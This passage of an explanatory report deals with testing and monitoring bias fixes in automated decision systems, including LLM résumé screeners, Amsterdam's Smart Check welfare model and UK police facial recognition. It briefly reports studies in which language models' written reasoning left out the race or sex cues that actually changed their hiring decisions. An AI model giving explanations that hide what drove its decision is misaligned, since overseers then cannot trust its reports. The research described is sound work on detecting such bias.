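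The researchers rebuilt the version for young adults from its published coefficients. They used data on 678 job seekers under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014, setting aside 30% of them for testing. The model predicted whether each person would work for at least 90 days in the next seven months, and it was right 67% of the time. About 66% of the young people did not find that much work, so a model that predicted this outcome for everyone would have done about as well.

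The most harmful error for a job seeker is a false prediction of success, because it means losing support they need. The table shows how often this happened to people who did not find work. The last two columns are estimates, calculated from the overall rate, the gap and women's share of this group in the study's data (about 36%).

| Model and measure | Accuracy | Wrongly denied support | Gap, women minus men | Women (estimate) | Men (estimate) |
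|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian model, unchanged | 67% | 7% | 19 points | 19% | 0% |
| Austrian model, error rates equalised | 64% | 11% | 4 points | 14% | 10% |
| Researchers' model, unchanged | 69% | 13% | 23 points | 28% | 5% |
| Researchers' model, reweighted data | 66% | 11% | 9 points | 17% | 8% |
| Researchers' model, fairness constraint | 66% | 13% | 0 points | 13% | 13% |
| Researchers' model, error rates equalised | 65% | 17% | 3 points | 19% | 16% |

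In the Austrian model, setting different thresholds for men and women to equalise their error rates nearly closed the gap, but the share of people who wrongly lost support rose from 7% to 11%. Women did somewhat better and men did much worse. This is known as levelling down, and readers would not see it in a report that gave only the gap. An organisation can make it visible by publishing each group's error rate before and after the change.

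Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most of the methods improved fairness without compromising performance. That is defensible for accuracy, which fell by only a few points, but harder to accept for the equalised Austrian model, which denied support to more of the people who needed it. The conclusion fits reweighting better, because reweighting reduced both the gap and the overall rate of wrongful denial. However, the test group contained only about 200 people, so a few cases could change how the methods rank.

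### Instructions and internal changes in language models

An employer that screens applicants with a language model seldom controls how the model is trained. The simplest measure is to instruct the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tested four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In simple tests, the difference in interview rates between Black and White candidates stayed at about two percentage points or less. When the researchers added a company's name, location and culture, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points in one open model, Mistral Small, and gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in three commercial models.

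Requiring the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test, changing a candidate's apparent race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and none of its explanations mentioned race or sex.

Tan and colleagues later found that asking for a short explanation before the verdict also did not reliably help, and that it made the disparities larger for some models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) partly addresses the problem that explanations can omit what influenced a decision. It describes an automated search that varies the input, looks for changes in the decision, and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions the cause. The search can find biases that nobody listed in advance, but it doesn't remove them.

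Karvonen and Marks had more success with a change inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the model on texts that differed in the person's race or sex, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, after scaling, to find the direction in which the groups differed.
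3. Whenever the model processed an application, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

For a single trait, the third step is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, and b is the midpoint. After the change, v′ · u equals b for every applicant, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

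The change usually kept the gap under 1 point and always under 2.5. It also reduced bias triggered by a college with mostly Black students, even though the researchers found the direction using other signals. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A cruder version, which set the signal to zero instead of the midpoint, left some models unable to give valid answers.

This is the best result so far for language models in hiring, but the method requires the employer or vendor to have access to the model's internals, which companies selling closed models rarely give. The tests covered only Black and White men and women, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions. Extending the method to disability or age would require finding and testing a separate direction for each.

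Two 2026 studies support looking inside the model. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave open models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. The models approved both groups equally, but the internal difference between the groups grew through most of the layers. By amplifying that difference in the middle of the model, the researchers could reverse nearly all of the decisions in some sets. The effect was much stronger in one direction than in the other, and the stronger direction differed between models. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that tests of hiring output often understate the distinctions a model makes internally. These findings make it risky to assume that a model with fair answers today will stay fair when the prompt changes, though neither shows that ordinary applicants got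 unfair decisions.

Developers also train models against bias before release, with mixed results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models with 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

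Better training probably explains much of this, though Gao and colleagues compared different models, not the same model before and after training. Their prompt was also short, and Karvonen and Marks found that fuller context can make a gap reappear. Gao and colleagues argue that a screener that favours either group fails the requirement of equal treatment, so reversing a bias does not count as success.

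Training can also create new gaps. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) compared models before and after the stage of training that turns them into assistants. When the models rated applicants from one to ten, exclusion rates ranged from 0.4% to 0.9% across age groups before that stage and from 47% to 55% after it. A developer who checked only race and sex would have missed the wider difference by age.

### Limiting the use

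Sometimes the best measure is to limit what the system is used for. The developers of the Latin American child-welfare model had left 16- and 17-year-olds out of training and testing, so the authorities could have stopped using it to score them. An employer could use its screening tool to pick promising applications to read first, but never to reject anyone.

Limits like these can reduce physical harm as well as bias. A hospital might let a triage tool raise a patient's priority above the nurse's rating but never lower it. If the tool misses an emergency, the nurse's rating still stands. The protection is incomplete because every patient who moves up the queue delays someone else, and nurses may become less careful if they expect the tool to catch their mistakes.

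Limits on how a system is used are practical for deployers because they require neither data on protected characteristics nor access to the model. They fail when staff work around them. For example, even if automatic rejection is banned, a recruiter who runs out of time will read only the applications the system marked as promising, so the rest are in effect rejected automatically.

The EDPS treats mitigation as a cycle in which an organisation applies a measure, checks whether it reduced the risk enough, and adds another if it did not. If no reasonable measure works, the organisation may have to meet its need in a different way. The Austrian model was 67% accurate, so that would have been a sensible conclusion whether or not the gender gap narrowed.

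### Human review and appeal

Human review is the most common safeguard. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. Review reduces bias only if the reviewer notices a bad recommendation and overrides it. This is difficult because bias is usually a pattern across many decisions, and a reviewer sees one file or a short list.

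Wilson and colleagues tested how biased AI recommendations affect people's hiring choices. They recruited 528 people online and gave them résumés for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two White men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was plainly unsuitable. Participants first chose without advice, then with recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real models.

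For high-status jobs, participants without advice favoured White candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when the AI moderately favoured White candidates and 90% when it recommended only White candidates. When the AI was biased against White candidates instead, the figures were 25% and 9%. Under moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's recommendations. In some conditions, even participants who called the advice poor or unimportant followed it.

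This is strong evidence that a quick human check can leave an AI's bias in place, but the four main candidates were equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often recruiters would accept a clearly worse candidate on an AI's advice. The participants also weren't professional recruiters doing their own jobs, although previous hiring experience made no significant difference in an exploratory analysis. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies have conflicting results on whether people amplify or reduce an AI's bias. In one of those studies, *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, participants could choose whether to use a model's advice.

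Defenders of human review argue that it has purposes beyond catching bias. A person can allow for circumstances that the designers did not foresee, take responsibility for the decision, and give reasons that an applicant can challenge. These are good reasons to keep a person involved, but they don't justify counting the review as a bias control without checking what it changes.

Training reviewers may help a little. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. The paper itself presents weaker evidence. The effect of task order depended on the status of the job, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Hiding the score until the reviewer has made a provisional choice is more promising, since participants chose evenly when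 they had no advice. The employer would lose much of the time that the software was meant to save, and the approach still needs testing with real recruiters.

An appeal comes after the decision and requires notice that software was involved, reasons specific enough to dispute, and a reviewer with the power to change the result. Appeals can help individuals, but they do little for a group if few people use them. In the original screening example, the tool rejects 1,120 qualified applicants from group A and 440 from group B. If one in 20 of them appeals and every appeal succeeds, the gap in true-positive rates shrinks only from 20 points to 19. If qualified people in group A appeal twice as often as those in group B, the gap grows to nearly 21 points.

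## Testing a measure before full release

A test of a mitigation measure checks whether the measure made the system better, while a test of the system checks whether it is good enough to use. A résumé screener can treat women and men equally for reasons unrelated to the employer's fix, and a fix can improve a screener that still isn't fit for use.

The tester needs a baseline, which is each group's error rates under the organisation's current process, even if people make the decisions. The tester also needs a target set before any results arrive, because otherwise almost any improvement can be called a success. For example, an employer might require that the pass rate for qualified women be within five percentage points of the rate for qualified men, and that the men's rate not fall. The test must also include a comparison that shows what would have happened without the fix.

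### How much of the gain comes from the fix

Suppose the supermarket chain hires through regional offices, and the vendor removes the screener's penalty for career gaps in half of them. Over six months, the selection ratio for women in those offices rises from 0.70 to 0.87. The ratio also rises in the offices that kept the old screener, perhaps because a new job advertisement attracted more experienced women. Looking only at the offices with the fix would therefore overstate its effect.

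| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the fix | 0.70 | 0.87 | +0.17 |
| Offices without the fix | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |

effect of the fix = (0.87 − 0.70) − (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.07

If 30% of men pass, a gain of 0.17 means that 51 more women pass for every 1,000 who apply. The fix accounts for only 21 of them. The offices without the fix also reached 0.80, so the chain would have met the four-fifths rule even if the fix had done nothing.

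Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that, without the fix, the ratio would have changed by the same amount in both sets of offices. The chain can partly check this by seeing whether the ratios in the two sets moved together in earlier months. The assumption fails if managers gave the fix first to offices that were already improving. The estimate will also be too low if recruiters in the other offices hear about the fix and start reading applications with career gaps more carefully, because the fix would then have caused part of the 0.10.

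### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

The easiest test is to rerun old cases. The developer scores last year's applications with and without the fix and compares the results. Both versions score the same people, so a change in the applicants can't explain the difference, and nobody's application is at risk. The hospital algorithm's manufacturer tested its new target this way. A rerun can't show how staff will react to the new scores, or whether the fix will work for next year's applicants. Gaps in the records also limit what it can show. For example, an employer with no performance data on rejected applicants can't tell whether the right ones now pass.

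Running the system silently solves the problem of old data, because the software scores new applications as they arrive. Staff don't see the scores and decide as they always have. The organisation can run the versions with and without the fix side by side and compare both with its staff's decisions, but it can't learn how people would use the scores. Withholding the scores can also become unethical. If a triage tool on silent trial identifies a dying patient whom the nurse has rated as stable, somebody has to act on it, so a hospital needs a rule for when to tell staff what the tool has found.

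In a limited pilot, the system affects real decisions for a short time or in a few places. It is the first design that can show whether recruiters follow the scores, ignore them or work around them. Some bias may not be visible before then. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that you can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. That is a reason to run a pilot, but also to keep it small and make its decisions easy to reverse. An organisation shouldn't start one if silent running has already revealed a serious gap, or if a mistake could cause someone to die or lose their home before anyone corrects it. A pilot without a comparison group also has the same weakness as the manager's 0.17, because the effect of the fix can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed at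 the same time.

The organisation can introduce the fix in stages, office by office, and use the offices still waiting as the comparison group. This suits organisations that couldn't train all their staff at once anyway. It is better to draw the order by lot, because if offices with keen managers go first, the managers' enthusiasm may account for some of the improvement. Further delay is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the fix works, because people in the later offices are still subject to the bias.

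A randomised comparison uses chance to decide which cases get the fix. With enough cases, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. The fix is then the most likely cause of any clear difference between them. But in hiring, randomising individual applicants can mislead because applicants compete for the same jobs. If the fix moves one woman into the top 50, it may push out another whom the old version scored, and the fix will appear to help more than it does. Randomising whole vacancies avoids most of this problem but requires far more applications than a small employer receives. Randomising is ethical only while there is real doubt about which version is better. An employer that already knows its screener marks women down unfairly can't give half of them the old version to get a cleaner estimate.

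### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam measured its baseline, tested a bias fix on old applications and then ran a live pilot. The public record is unusually full because the city gave reporters the model's code and ran their tests on data that privacy law barred it from sharing. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story through the people involved.

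When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. According to a city official, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection.

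The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged any that scored above 0.56. The city excluded sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. It also chose a type of model that let staff inspect how it calculated scores.

The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, aiming to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, the original model was biased against non-Dutch applicants, wrongly flagging 17.7% of them compared with 13.7% of Dutch applicants. Another measure suggested the opposite bias, because 39.6% of flagged Dutch applicants had done nothing to warrant an investigation, compared with 33.3% of flagged non-Dutch applicants. The city's choice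 is easy to defend, because an unnecessary home visit harms the person who receives it no matter how accurate the other flags are.

The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and men 14% more often than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, a step the Pulitzer Center's article describes as rare. The caseworkers instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

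To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants almost disappeared. The city didn't try to correct any other gap. The reweighting also made the model less fair to full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than other people. Still, internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. In its Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city said the model treated groups more equally than current practice on "almost all sensitive characteristics".

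The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not. Its objections led the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everybody was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality might leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postcodes. A better test could have addressed de Zwart's warning, but testing could not have settled the council's objection, which was about whether the city should use such a system at all.

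The live pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias had changed direction:

| | Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | Women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more | Wrongly flagged women more |
| Original model, old applications | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more | Wrongly flagged men 14% more |
| Reweighted model, old applications | About equal | Still wrongly flagged men more |
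| Reweighted model, live pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more | Wrongly flagged women 22% more |

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance of finding a real problem barely changed from the caseworkers' record. Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform on the city, reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. Lighthouse Reports published its data and code, so its account is easier to check. Neither account can rest on a proper comparison, because the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says a person also reviewed each application, but the city describes enforcement staff checking the applications the model had flagged,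 which is not the same as screening all of them independently.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year of testing, but conceded that the city couldn't rule out that the model was discriminating. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

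Stopping was defensible, because the model hadn't clearly delivered the benefits meant to justify the risk. But no pilot of 1,600 people could meet the standard of "definitely", and the city had apparently not agreed on a lower one. Its audit office had urged it to discuss with the city council how certain it should be that an algorithm is free of bias. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter of 10 October that doesn't mention Smart Check, the city executive promised proposals for the first half of 2024, but the pilot was over by then. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, which Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called "a bit like no decision". The caseworkers' errors had fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, just as the model's did in the pilot.

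### Why the bias reversed

Chance is the simplest explanation. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, or 10%. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 of them were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of men instead, and the rate for women was again 22% higher, that probability would be about 4%. So chance could plausibly explain the gap, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged overall. Chance is a less convincing explanation for both reversals together, although the same few cases could have contributed to both.

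The applicants had also changed. The old applications dated partly from the pandemic, and the pilot took place more than a year later. The training data were even less typical, since more than half of those past cases had warranted an investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data will overestimate how many people need investigating, and Lighthouse Reports concludes that the 0.56 threshold was probably too low. That would explain the extra investigations, which the city could have reduced by raising the threshold, but not why the errors moved from one group to another.

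A third possibility is that the reweighting fitted the old data too closely. The city apparently tested the reweighted model on the same applications that had exposed the bias, so the near-perfect balance may have been partly due to chance patterns in those applications. This could explain the reversal by nationality if the correction was too strong for the new applicants. It does not explain the reversal between women and men well, because the city never reweighted by sex.

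Staff may also have judged cases differently in the pilot. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. Experts labeled the old applications knowing that their labels would have no consequences, while investigators in the pilot were handling live claims. If the investigators were stricter or more lenient with some groups than the experts had been, the measured bias would change even if the model's scores did not.

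The available evidence doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Scoring the pilot applications with the original model would have helped, if experts had also investigated the people whom only that model flagged. If the original model also proved biased against Dutch applicants, the reweighting could not be the main cause. The city could also have sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers for the first screening. This would have shown whether the model was fairer than the process it was meant to replace, which mattered more to the decision than whether the model was free of bias.

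### Fixes that work on only one dataset

Disappointments like Amsterdam's are a common risk with bias fixes, because developers usually try several and keep the one that scores best. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a fix, and each leaves a true gap of six percentage points between two groups. With around 500 qualified applicants in each group, sampling error will typically put a measured gap off by about three points. If the errors are independent, the best-looking version will typically show a gap of only about one point. If the developer chooses that version, the measured gap will be back near six the next year, even though neither the software nor the applicant pool has changed. Versions tested on the same people tend to share some of their errors, so the best result usually understates the gap by less than this, but the understatement grows with the number of versions tried.

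Reweighting gives some training records more weight than others to close the gap in outcomes between groups in the training data. In an example from *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a paper describing an open toolkit for bias testing, it cuts a gap of about 20 percentage points between women's and men's rates of high income to nearly zero. Checking the gap in the reweighted training data confirms that the code ran correctly, but a developer needs data about people outside the training set to find out whether reweighting makes the model's decisions fairer.

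The usual remedy is to divide the data into three parts. The developer trains on one part, compares versions on another, and uses the last part once, to test the chosen version. If the developer adjusts the fix after a disappointing result and tests again on the same data, the second test is no longer independent. Dividing the data also leaves less for each step, which matters most for small groups. If only 60 disabled people applied, a third of them is 20 people, too few to show much.

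How the developer splits the data into training and test sets can matter as much as the fix. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* describes another model that first had a bias figure of 0.40, measured as the average distance between groups' false-positive rate ratios. The developers suspected that the test set was unrepresentative, so they mixed old and new cases before splitting them again, and the figure fell to 0.16. But a system in use always meets cases that are newer than its training data, so a test on the most recent cases is usually more realistic. The split also needs to be recorded. When Amsterdam officials reran the Smart Check analysis for reporters, they couldn't reproduce which cases had gone into training and which into testing, so the original results are harder to check.

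A written plan, fixed before the final test, makes it much harder to choose a flattering result. For the supermarket chain, the plan would name the version of the fix, the offices and dates, the groups to compare, the measure and the target. It would also set a minimum number of applications, so that nobody can stop the test early after a good week, and a level of harm at which the test must stop immediately. Staff can still run other analyses afterwards, and may learn a lot from them, as long as they label them as unplanned and confirm any surprising result on new applicants.

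The plan also needs a rule for unclear results, because a small pilot will often produce them. The chain could agree to extend the test by three months if the estimated gap is below its limit but still uncertain, and to keep reading every application by hand after any other unclear result. Agreeing on this in advance is easier than after a year's work, when the people who built the fix and its critics disagree about whether to give it more time.

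## Monitoring the measures while the system is in use

A bias fix that passed its tests can still disappear after release. A vendor's update may undo it, staff may stop following it, or a manager may drop it because it costs too much. It can also stop working while still in place because the applicants have changed. Compliance monitoring checks whether the fix is still in place and an effectiveness check tests whether it still works, so they need different records.

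### Checking that a measure is still in place

Suppose the vendor has removed the résumé screener's penalty for career gaps, and the supermarket chain has told recruiters to read every application the tool rejects before the rejection goes out. The chain now has to keep track of both the software change and whether recruiters are reading those applications.

For the software, the chain needs a log of the model version, the cut-off and, if the screener is a language model, the exact instructions. Each entry should give the date of the change, the reason and the person who approved it. The chain should also record the version number behind each decision. If the pass rate for women drops in March, it can then see whether the drop began with an update.

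The chain's own log won't show changes that the vendor makes on its servers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, collects the difficulties that practitioners described at three workshops and in 87 papers. One was keeping up with rapid vendor releases and checking new features before they go live. The chain can catch unannounced changes by scoring the same 200 pairs of résumés every week. The résumés in each pair are identical except for a career gap, and after the fix they should score the same. A language model's answers vary, so the warning sign is a consistent difference in one direction.

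Human review is harder to monitor, because an access log shows that a recruiter opened a file but not that the recruiter read it. A better check is to have a second recruiter reread a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the score or the first decision. The chain can also plant a few strong applications with artificially low scores and count how many the recruiters advance. Results from small samples are uncertain. If a check of 60 files finds that recruiters read all of them, they could still be skipping about one in 20 overall.

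The override rate is the share of the tool's recommendations that staff reverse. A low rate may mean that the tool is usually right or that nobody is checking. The blind rereading helps to show which. If it finds that 10% of the tool's rejections were wrong, and recruiters reverse only 2% of rejections, they are catching at most a fifth of the errors. The chain should also compare override rates between groups, because recruiters who reverse rejections of men more often than those of women can undo the fix. It shouldn't set a target for the rate, though. Participants in the NIST workshops raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being informative once people are under pressure to meet it. Recruiters with an override quota of 10% would soon reverse 10% of recommendations, whether or not those recommendations were wrong.

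Someone also has to combine these records. The vendor may have the score, the chain's recruitment software may have the decision, and the reason may be only in the recruiter's memory. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logs as a barrier to monitoring, along with staff using AI services through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

### The fix that UK police withdrew

UK police can compare a photo of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests, forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month. The software scores how similar each custody photo is to the suspect's photo and returns those above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps more innocent people out of the results but also removes some correct matches.

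In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025), Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to show how police chiefs reversed one such change. In September 2024, police chiefs learned from a review commissioned by the Home Office that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which by its own account significantly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

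The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the test results, which are based on photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. A false match here means the software returned someone even though the person in the photo was not in the database.

| Threshold | Correct match found | False match, everyone | White women | Black women | Black men |
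|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% | 26.8% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold forces now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* reports that, at the police setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, the software did this well only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where roughly one in ten or more of the searches using a Black woman's photo produced a false match. The rates in police use could be quite different, because the police database is about a hundred times larger than the test database and CCTV images are worse than the volunteers' photos.

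The police had a reasonable concern, because a tool that stops producing leads may leave crimes unsolved, and blurred images of the right person could easily fall below a high threshold. But the drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because those figures include both right and wrong suggestions. In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match and about 7% of the correct ones. The police could have followed up a sample of the suggestions that only the lower threshold produced and counted how many identified the right person. The published accounts mention no such count, and without one the case for reversing the fix was weak. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights.

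The Home Office defended the arrangement by pointing to human review. A trained operator and an investigator must both examine any match, and officers must look for other evidence before they act. After the tests, the police reissued their training and guidance on these checks. This review is difficult because the software picks out the most similar faces from millions, so even a wrong suggestion may look convincing.

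In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that some investigators didn't know a facial recognition match was only intelligence, and some acted on matches without enough corroboration, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). In a small number of cases, relying too heavily on a match led to inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells face comparison software, reports that the inspection also found police did not always log their use of the tool.

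CaraComp reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That is well above the 56% recorded before the threshold was raised, so the police had probably not restored the higher threshold, although a change in the images or the counting method could also have increased the figure.

The police chiefs' documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but that is weak reassurance when forces keep patchy records. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police conceded to one man, Choudhury, that his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force still denied racial profiling, on the grounds that officers had assessed the images themselves before arresting him.

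The police documented the decision to change the threshold and its effect on bias, but few people outside the police had a chance to object. According to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024. The ICO, the data protection regulator, heard about it only in late November 2025. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Anyone who weakens a safeguard should therefore have to notify somebody who doesn't benefit from the change.

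The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm and planned to test it in operation in early 2026. In a separate review of police facial recognition, the ICO found compliance "inconsistent overall" and asked for clearer records and senior oversight (Local Government Lawyer, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). The Home Office has promised new legislation and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026).

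### What to track, and against which baseline

The laboratory's figures also show why monitoring only the ratio between groups can mislead. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cut the false-match rate for Black women from 71.6% to 9.9%, but increased the ratio of their rate to that of White women from about five to almost 100. A dashboard with only the ratio would show bias getting much worse, although false matches fell in every group. A selection ratio can mislead in the other direction, because it can improve when fewer people are selected from the favoured group and no more are selected from the other. An organisation should therefore track each group's rate as well as the comparison between them.

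The supermarket chain should track the pass rate for each group, the share of qualified applicants who pass (estimated by blind rereading), and complaints and appeals. It should also record how many applicants decline to state their group, because a change in that number can shift the other figures. Voluntary feedback is useful for finding problems but not for measuring how common they are. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that people either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

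The baseline should stay the same from month to month. Suppose the selection ratio starts at 0.87 and the chain compares each month with the one before, investigating any fall of more than 5%. A steady decline of 1% a month would never trigger an investigation, but after a year the ratio would be 0.77. The chain should compare its results with the rates before the fix and the rates the fix achieved in testing. Rao and colleagues found practitioners still asking whether anyone had established baselines, and calling for agement on how large a deviation should trigger a review.

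They also report no agreement on how often to check. A sensible schedule depends on how quickly harm and data build up. The chain can check software settings every day, because any unapproved change matters, and a sample of human reviews every month, but it will need to wait longer to assess outcomes. Any vendor update or change to the job requirements should trigger an extra check.

### What one month's figures can show

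Suppose the fix raised group B's pass rate from 21% to 26% while group A's stayed at 30%, so the selection ratio rose from 0.70 to 0.87. About 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B apply each year, or about 667 and 167 a month.

Even if the software never changes, the monthly ratio will vary because different people apply. Statisticians usually estimate this variation on the logarithm of the ratio, where doubling and halving are equally large changes:

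standard error = √[(1 − pA) ÷ (nA × pA) + (1 − pB) ÷ (nB × pB)]

Here pA and pB are the pass rates, and nA and nB are the numbers of applicants. For one month:

√[0.70 ÷ (667 × 0.30) + 0.74 ÷ (167 × 0.26)] = √(0.0035 + 0.0170) = 0.143

Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.143), or 1.32, gives a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.15. A month in which the fix works well could therefore look like serious bias against group B or a slight preference for it. Group B contributes most of the uncertainty because it is smaller, so more applicants from group A would barely narrow the interval.

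The next table compares a fix that still works with one that has failed completely, leaving the true ratio back at 0.70. The last two columns show how often the chain would be wrong if it raised an alarm whenever the measured ratio fell below 0.78, roughly halfway between the two true ratios.

| Data pooled over | 95% interval, fix working | 95% interval, fix failed | False alarms | Missed failures |
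|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.65–1.15 | 0.51–0.96 | 23% | 25% |
| 3 months | 0.74–1.02 | 0.58–0.84 | 10% | 12% |
| 6 months | 0.77–0.97 | 0.62–0.80 | 4% | 5% |
| 12 months | 0.80–0.94 | 0.64–0.77 | 1% | 1% |

A monthly check can't reliably distinguish a working fix from a failed one. A year's data can, but if the fix has failed, about 100 people in group B will have missed out on a pass by then. A partial failure is even harder to detect.

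### Faster alarms, and false ones

Pooling months is the simplest remedy, and a rolling three-month figure is probably the best compromise for an employer of this size. Testing each month separately as well would bring back the false alarms, since a 5% chance of a false alarm each month means a 46% chance of at least one in a year.

A sequential test uses each result as it arrives and accounts for the repeated checking. For every applicant from group B, the analyst compares how likely the result is at the old pass rate of 21% and at the improved rate of 26%. A rejection adds ln(0.79 ÷ 0.74), or 0.065, to a running total, and a pass subtracts 0.214. The analyst concludes that the fix has failed if the total reaches 2.94, and that it works if the total reaches −2.94. These limits keep each kind of error to about 5%. If the fix has failed, the test needs about 400 group B applicants on average,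 compared with nearly 800 for an equally accurate test with a fixed sample size.

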